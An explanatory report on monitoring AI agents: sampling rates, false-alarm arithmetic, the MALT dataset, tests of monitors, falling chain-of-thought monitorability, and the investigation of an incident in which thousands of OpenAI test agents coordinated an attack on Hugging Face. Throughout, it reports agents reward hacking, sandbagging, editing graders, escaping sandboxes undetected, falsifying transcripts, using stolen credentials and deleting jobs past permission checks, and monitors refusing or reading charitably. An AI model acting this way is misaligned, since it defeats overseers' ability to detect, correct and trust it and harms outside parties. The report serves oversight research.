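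According to the blog post, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk happened in traffic sampled at only 0.2%. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its monitoring missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. US Rep. Casar's office noted in a letter that Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

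This matters for one of Anthropic's main arguments about risk, which is that a model would have to misbehave many times to cause a catastrophe, so monitors would probably catch it at least once. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz replies that 141,006 evaluation runs had unintended internet access and nobody noticed until the review in July. The objection is strong for evaluations but weaker for coding agents, whose traffic Anthropic reads at a much higher rate. Even there, repeated attempts make detection more likely only if they happen where a monitor is reading.

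A larger monitoring budget doesn't help when an agent's activity isn't logged. In one case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't check because it has no monitoring record.

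In its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic said it hoped to widen its internal monitoring. On 31 August it announced that offline monitoring now covered most other forms of internal agentic work with its frontier models, but it gave no new sampling rates. GovAI has asked companies to publish the share of outputs they monitor for each type of use, because a company-wide average could hide a rate of 0.2% in the use that most needs attention.

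## False alarms, human reviewers and tests of deployed monitors

Even when a monitor reads every transcript, people have to decide which of its alarms are real. The amount of work this takes depends heavily on the base rate, the share of transcripts that are bad. Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts, 1% of them bad, and a monitor with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The monitor flags 980 of the 1,000 bad transcripts and 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in six is real.

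If π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table applies the same monitor to 100,000 transcripts at different base rates.

| Bad transcripts | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 1% | 980 | 4,950 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

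Better recall would hardly change this, because at a base rate of 1% the monitor misses only 20 bad transcripts. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would remove 4,455 false alarms, and two thirds of the remaining alarms would be real.

Anthropic's researchers read about 50 flagged records a week. At that pace, 5,930 alarms would take more than two years to review. If the 100,000 transcripts arrived every week, the false-positive rate could be no higher than about 0.05% for the researchers to keep up with the false alarms alone. Reviewers who have just dismissed a run of false alarms may also be quicker to dismiss a real one.

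### Transcripts with known answers

To measure a monitor's recall and false alarms, a developer needs transcripts already labelled as bad or harmless. METR (2025) built the MALT dataset because it had begun to use monitors in its own evaluations and had no labelled data to check them against. It holds 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

Most of MALT's labels concern reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In one run, an agent had to make a training script faster, and it submitted a link to the original model instead of training one. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming, which an agent might do to hide a dangerous ability from evaluators.

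| Type of transcript | Number |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, without any prompting | 103 |
| Giving up early, without any prompting | 32 |
| Reasoning about elements of the task, without any prompting | 15 |
| Other behaviour, such as hard-coded answers, without any prompting | 34 |
| Sandbagging or sabotage on METR's instructions | 1,505 |
| Harmless, confirmed by a reviewer | 1,014 |
| Presumed harmless, with no manual review | 8,229 |

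Some transcripts have more than one label. In the part that people reviewed, 62% of transcripts are bad. The monitor with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would look excellent there, because 97% of its alarms would be real. METR warns that the frequency of its labels is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is.

METR estimates that 6% of the transcripts presumed harmless are mislabeled. Even a perfect monitor would therefore appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6% on them, so METR reported monitoring results only for the reviewed transcripts.

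The examples of misconduct have weaknesses too. METR found the reward hacking partly by looking for unusual scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit". Misconduct that left no such clue is probably missing from the collection, which would make a monitor's recall look better than it is. The sandbagging runs that METR prompted all came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The sandbagging is often obvious, and METR thinks agents could be subtler.

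METR compared its monitors at a false-positive rate of 5%, roughly what its staff could handle during an evaluation. The best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Hiding the agents' reasoning made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the code. (Few of the reward-hacking runs had visible reasoning, so that comparison is weak.)

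Some misses were surprisingly basic. One agent, asked to speed up a program, altered the clock so that the program appeared to run a thousand times faster. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and described the agent's changes as valid optimisations. METR also found that monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. This limits what a developer can gain by moving the threshold, because few transcripts would be classified differently.

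### The same test a year later

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's test in October with two of the original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also added a second dataset of risky actions that agents had taken in ordinary use, since MALT contains only test tasks.

The strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging in MALT at a 5% false-positive rate. Every model caught a run in which OpenAI's o3 had edited the grading function so that its work would always pass. o3 had written in its reasoning that the official scorer would now accept every submission.

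Detection of reward hacking thus improved noticeably in a year, while detection of sandbagging hardly changed. One likely reason is that some sandbagging leaves too little evidence in the transcript. An agent that imitates a weaker model can produce the same transcript as one that is weaker, so even a better monitor can't tell them apart from a single run. METR suggests comparing an agent's performance across tasks instead.

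Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to judge the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have got them to answer, but kept METR's wording almost unchanged so that the results would be comparable. The refusals don't show that these models would be poor monitors, but a developer who switches to a newer model needs to check that it still answers, and should not count a refusal as a clean verdict.

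Hall and Thompson concluded that the monitors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misconduct, because lowering the threshold multiplies false alarms. But they considered the monitors extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

### Estimating how common misconduct is

A monitor can be wrong about many individual transcripts and still support a good estimate of the total, provided that the developer knows its error rates. The share of transcripts it flags, q, consists of true and false alarms:

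q = πr + (1 − π)f

Solving for the base rate gives:

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example, the monitor flags 5.93% of transcripts. The estimate is (5.93 − 5) / (98 − 5), or 1%, which is correct even though nobody has checked which alarms are real.

When misconduct is rare, most alarms are false, so a small error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the developer put the false-positive rate at 5.5% instead of 5%, the same 5.93% of transcripts flagged would imply a base rate of 0.46%. At 6%, the estimate would be negative. A test on 1,014 harmless transcripts, the number in MALT, is too small to measure the false-positive rate precisely enough. A result of 5% on that test is compatible with a true rate from just under 4% to about 6.5%, and so with a base rate from zero to about 2.3%.

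The rate of misconduct is much easier to estimate when misconduct is common. At a base rate of 20%, the monitor would flag 23.6% of transcripts, and the same half-point error in the assumed false-positive rate would lower the estimate only to 19.6%. Changes in the rate over time are also easier to estimate. If the share of transcripts flagged rises from 5.93% to 6.86% and the monitor's error rates stay the same, misconduct has risen by one percentage point. An error in the assumed false-positive rate barely affects this result because it cancels out when one share is subtracted from the other.

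Reviewers can also check a random sample of the alarms. Suppose they read 300 of the 5,930 and find that 50 are real. The developer can then estimate that about 990 of all the alarms are real, give or take about 250, without knowing the false-positive rate in advance.

The missed cases are harder to count. If reviewers read 300 of the 94,070 transcripts that the monitor cleared and find nothing wrong, up to 1% of the cleared transcripts, or about 940, could still be bad. The true number in this example is 20. Hall and Thompson's distinction is therefore sound for fairly common misconduct, but a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate gives a poor estimate of anything that happens in one session in a thousand.

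### From an alarm to a human decision

A monitor's recall measures only one stage of the process. In this invented example, 1,000 bad transcripts pass through a company's whole system:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Bad transcripts left | Figure that GovAI wants published |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the transcript | 60% | 600 | Share of outputs monitored, by type of use |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 540 | |
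| Later filters keep it | 70% | 378 | Share of test attacks that reach a person |
| A reviewer escalates it | 80% | 302 | Share of those attacks that reviewers escalate |

The company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90% of bad transcripts, even though people act on only 30% of them. GovAI found that outsiders couldn't calculate the share acted on at any company from published information. As far as it knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their offline monitoring.

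The last stage, human review, is easy to overlook because companies test monitors more readily than their own staff. To test reviewers fairly, a company would have to put test transcripts into the ordinary queue without telling them. Reviewers who know that a batch contains attacks will probably read it more carefully than the hundredth alarm of a normal week.

OpenAI has since said that it tests its monitor with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only misconduct that somebody noticed. Simulated attacks, if realistic enough, can cover cases that haven't happened yet. Audits could uncover real misses if the auditors also read sessions the monitor cleared, but they would need a very large sample to find rare misses.

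### Claims that outsiders can test

In September 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that these evaluators examine the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and the models' alignment. It also recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious findings.

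In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models, proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

In November, monika_j and Hobbhahn applied this approach to monitoring with their six claims, beginning with coverage, capability and trust. They are concerned with whether anyone would notice if an agent subverted its monitor, and whether the company would disclose the incident appropriately. They do not cover sandboxes or other measures that contain an agent.

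The coverage claim is that monitors operate everywhere the company uses its models internally. A single counterexample disproves it, such as the compaction events that OpenAI's monitor skipped or the Anthropic session that nobody logged. An evaluator with access to a company's systems can look for such gaps, but an outsider has to rely on the company's account.

Capability means that the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which a model operates inside the company without permission or proper oversight. A successful test proves less than a failed one, because a monitor that catches all of 50 simulated attacks could still miss about 6% of similar attacks and an unknown share of other kinds.

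The claim that a monitor can be trusted is harder to test, because a high score on attacks written by people doesn't show that the monitor would report a copy of itself. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

### Agents that are becoming harder to monitor

A test result can also go out of date when the agents change. In May 2026, AISI predicted that AI systems would become harder to oversee, and it has since tracked the properties that monitors depend on. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) gives figures from the December study by Taylor and colleagues.

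Monitors that read an agent's chain of thought rely on the agent needing to reason in writing. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best earlier model. More misconduct could therefore now happen without appearing in the chain of thought.

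Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models omit content from their reasoning in ordinary use.

Another experiment measured how often agents escaped from a simulated sandbox, which restricts what they can reach, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off succeeded in 45% of the runs where it made an attempt, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). The newest model that AISI tested, code-named DERWENT, scored 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

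Models may also behave differently during a test. In one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of its runs. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told they were being monitored. A monitor's results on evaluation transcripts may therefore not carry over to ordinary work, where agents have less reason to suspect a test.

凤凰网 also reports that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than its predecessors, and that OpenAI's agents had tried to alter their own run records. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than those of earlier models. The post predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring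 will very probably be unable to do its present job within a year.

An OpenAI team that included Pachocki (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better basic training and some design changes improve a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The team calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

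On MALT, monitors without access to the agents' reasoning had the most trouble detecting sandbagging, so detection of sandbagging will probably worsen first. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### What short tests leave unproved

Good results on short transcripts don't establish a monitor's false-negative or false-positive rate on long ones. *Classifier Context Rot* showed that recall can fall as transcripts get longer. The false-positive rate can also change, either because the monitor becomes more or less likely to flag harmless behavior or because it reads more chunks, each of which may trigger a false alarm.

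Suppose a fifth of the developer's 100,000 sessions are much longer than any in its test set, and 1% of both the short and the long sessions are bad. On the short sessions, the monitor performs as it did in testing, with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. The table shows what happens if it performs differently on the long sessions and the developer, unaware of this, uses the test figures to estimate the base rate.

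| Performance on long sessions | Alarms | Estimated base rate | Bad sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 5,930 | 1% | 20 |
| 60% recall, 12% false positives | 7,240 | 2.4% | 96 |
| 60% recall, 1% false positives | 5,062 | 0.07% | 96 |

In the second row, the developer would think misconduct was more than twice as common as it is. In the third, misconduct would seem to have almost disappeared, although the monitor was missing nearly five times as many cases as expected. The estimates can therefore be wrong even when monitors are used for the purpose that suits them best.

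A short test also gives little evidence of whether a monitor can connect a rule with an action 300,000 tokens later, or whether a reviewer can confirm the alarm. A better test would place the same violation in transcripts of several lengths, pair each with a harmless version, and report the rates of missed violations and false alarms at each length. The developer could then set a separate threshold for long sessions.

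The main obstacle is labelling. One person would need about 25 hours to confirm that a 500,000-token session is harmless, and about 13 working years to do this for 1,000 sessions. Developers can instead join shorter transcripts that people have already checked, as Martin and Roger did, but the joined transcript is less like a real session.

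## AI analysts and the Hugging Face incident

The fullest public account of language models reading the record of a large group of agents comes from the investigation of a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

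Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They soon found a way to cheat, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject the result. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer.

OpenAI had run the test without the automatic review it applies to its public products. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents on the same test that were passing each other messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it with the attack the next day.

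### Reading 1,300 transcripts

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, tried to work out what the agents had done and why. They spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens.

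*Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to roughly 10,000 novels. At 100,000 words per novel, one person would need about 33 working years to read them all.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI analysts, which were agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. An analyst could direct sub-agents, and these could direct others in turn. Much of the work took the form of sweeps, each of which looked for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people:

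1. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript, one context window at a time. It listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance.
2. An analyst read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others. It could also send a sub-agent to read a whole transcript and answer questions about it.
3. The analyst wrote a report on how common the behaviour was, with the most notable examples.

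The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, along with many smaller analyses. They estimate that the work used about $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI supplied free. That is around $300 per transcript, whereas reading 800,000 tokens once costs about $4 at the list price of Opus 4.8. Even if the transcripts were several times longer than that, most of the credits probably went to reading them repeatedly and following up on what the sweeps found.

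OpenAI also raised the analysts' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read the equivalent of 10,000 novels in just over three minutes. But people still had to read what the analysts wrote, which came to well over a thousand pages. Many pages were hard to understand, and the analysts often failed to highlight the most important findings.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity filters interfered with the analysis, so OpenAI had to switch them off. An investigator who discovers this problem during an emergency could lose time.

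### Tracing messages between agents

A transcript showed what one agent did, and the message board showed what the agents told each other, usually in compressed and cryptic language. The investigators had to connect the two to find out who had influenced whom. At first they thought PHASEONE was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and they did not learn until their third visit that it was an agent's name.

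To make these connections, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the five most important messages an agent had written in each context window and the ten most important it had read and acted on, and explained what each meant in context. The investigators could then match a message in its writer's transcript with the same message in a reader's. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent.

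The matching produced about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, many more than the board held, probably because it counted some twice and included others that agents had tried but failed to post.

The investigators also used message tracing to test whether they had the right transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board and had an analyst search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93 messages. It linked six others to an agent without finding the action, mostly because part of that agent's transcript was missing. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. This is probably right, although a sample of 100 is too small to rule out a share of about 95%.

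A similar test on the second visit had shown how much an analyst's search can miss. The investigators had only about 285 transcripts at the time, and they found the writers of three out of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more carefully and found six. The error didn't change the investigators' conclusion, because either figure meant that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set.

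### What the analysts got wrong

Some of the analysts' mistakes were basic. One missed a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and the investigators didn't realise this for some time. Another invented several differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them.

The sweeps raised false alarms and also missed real cases. A search for agents that had thought about alerting people produced ten hits, but only three to six were genuine. None of those agents alerted anyone. A search for falsified transcripts found 96 but missed others, including the transcript of the agent that had started the message board.

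GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and described the change in a way that made it seem harmless. The analyst that wrote up the case did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive.

The investigators asked another AI analyst to review the case. It replied that the first account might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the board (the agents' own message board) and might have thought it had the code owner's approval too. Albergotti compares this reasoning to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job.

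A second opinion from the same model therefore did more harm than good here. Both analysts could see the agent's reasons for its actions, and the second apparently gave those reasons more weight. The analysts might have done better if they had been told that agents couldn't authorise each other to break into a company. The investigators got somewhat better results by changing their prompts, but they don't report testing this remedy.

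This tendency matters most for the findings about deception. The sweeps suggested that agents often reasoned about how to get past automatic checks but rarely about how to deceive people. Analysts that describe deception too charitably could produce that result even if it were false. The investigators also suspected that the analysts made the agents' work look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

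GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident it was analyzing. About 5% of the agents involved ran it, and the rest ran an unreleased research model. The worry about models monitoring their own copies therefore applied here. Wijk and colleagues did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they couldn't rule it out and weren't confident they would have caught it.

The known errors look more like poor judgement than sabotage, because an unfinished figure or an invented difference between datasets would not protect the agents. Another developer's models would have been a useful comparison, but the investigators name only OpenAI models as analysts.

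### What people checked

The investigators read many of the board's messages and parts of many transcripts. Analysts had chosen most of those parts, although the investigators also read some picked at random and some that OpenAI's researchers had pointed out. The investigators could therefore catch something the analysts had misread more easily than something they had missed. They also ran short of time and hardly used the reports from some of the sweeps.

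Some findings consequently have much better support than others.

| Finding | Where it came from | How well the investigators could check it |
|---|---|---|
| When each action happened | Clock times in the transcripts, with estimates for the steps between them | Median error of 12 seconds in about 139,000 tests, though the worst error was about nine hours |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | A sweep of all the transcripts | No error rate reported |
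| 97 of 100 agents joined at least partly to learn about the scorer or gain access to it | Labels that analysts gave to the agents' reasoning | No time to inspect the labels in detail |
| What kind of work each message was about | Labels from GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model | Two categories merged because the model couldn't reliably tell them apart |

Nobody measured the AI analysts' overall error rate, and the investigators could list only the errors that somebody noticed. To measure the rate, people would have had to read a random sample of transcripts without the analysts' help, and even 30 transcripts of a million tokens each would have taken about 1,500 hours.

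### Gaps and false entries

The record was incomplete. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its computing environment had reset to an earlier state and erased the latest entries. Some transcripts ended too early. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Agents also communicated elsewhere, but apparently much less.

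In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had tampered with at least one tool call, so the transcript did not show what had really happened. They did this to learn how to fool the scorer, and all the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

A more ambitious falsification might leave no trace in a transcript, so finding no trace is only weak evidence that none happened. The investigators argue more convincingly that agents would probably have made some intermediate attempts before a perfect one, and no such attempts were found. A developer could check this more directly by comparing the transcripts with a separate log that the agents could not access.

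The investigators learned about the false entries only on their third visit. An earlier sweep for deception had missed them, and the investigators ran a sweep designed to find them after a follow-up analysis had uncovered some examples. The writer Robin Sloan points out a general weakness of this way of working. People who ask a model about a set of documents get answers to their questions, but they miss the new questions that come from reading the documents themselves.

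### Faster work and less certain conclusions

Wijk and colleagues judge that, in the time they had, the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI. Three people reading twelve hours a day for six days would have got through about 0.3% of the transcripts.

But they are less confident in their conclusions than they would be about a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors and written more useful reports.

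The main outline of the incident is fairly well supported, because it also appears in OpenAI's account, which draws on the company's security records. The two accounts are not fully independent, since the outside assessment informed OpenAI's analysis. More detailed claims, such as why particular agents joined the attack, depend much more on the analysts.

METR (2026) had already found signs of this weakness. Agents could complete large software projects when progress was easy to verify, but did significantly worse when the work required strategic judgement or an understanding of adversaries. An investigation like this one requires both, and its results are hard to verify.

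Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation" and concluded more broadly that there are no good methods yet for overseeing large groups of agents, or "swarms". The AI analysts were about as capable as the agents in the incident, but each could read only a tiny fraction of the record, and they had trouble getting informative work from their sub-agents. Greenblatt thinks this kind of oversight is getting harder faster than better models are making it easier.

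Greenblatt also expects later cases to lack some of the advantages of this one. These agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language, and the investigators had no strong reason to think their AI analysts would sabotage the work. Future incidents may involve far more activity, for instance if teams of agents run entire companies.

This is an informed opinion based largely on one case, and some of the difficulty came from the circumstances. The data arrived in stages, the transcripts didn't record when each action happened, and the investigators had to build many of their tools during the investigation. A developer could save time and prevent some errors by preparing better logs and tools in advance, but people could still read only a small part of the record.

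### The terms of access

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and agreed with them on seven questions. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how OpenAI had responded. The investigators couldn't run new tests on the research model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report and allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning.

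Critics objected that an investigation on these terms was not truly independent, especially as OpenAI also decides whether to invite the same people back. The investigators took no payment except the credits, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report discloses. They acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from letting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

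OpenAI's willingness to provide more data counts in its favour. It invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps, and much of what they now consider central to the story came from the last visit. But OpenAI let them in voluntarily, as Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes, so the next company to have such an incident could refuse.

The outside team's review did not cover some of the most serious events. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) says the team examined a narrow slice of the episode. The period it reviewed ended on 13 July, six days before agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.
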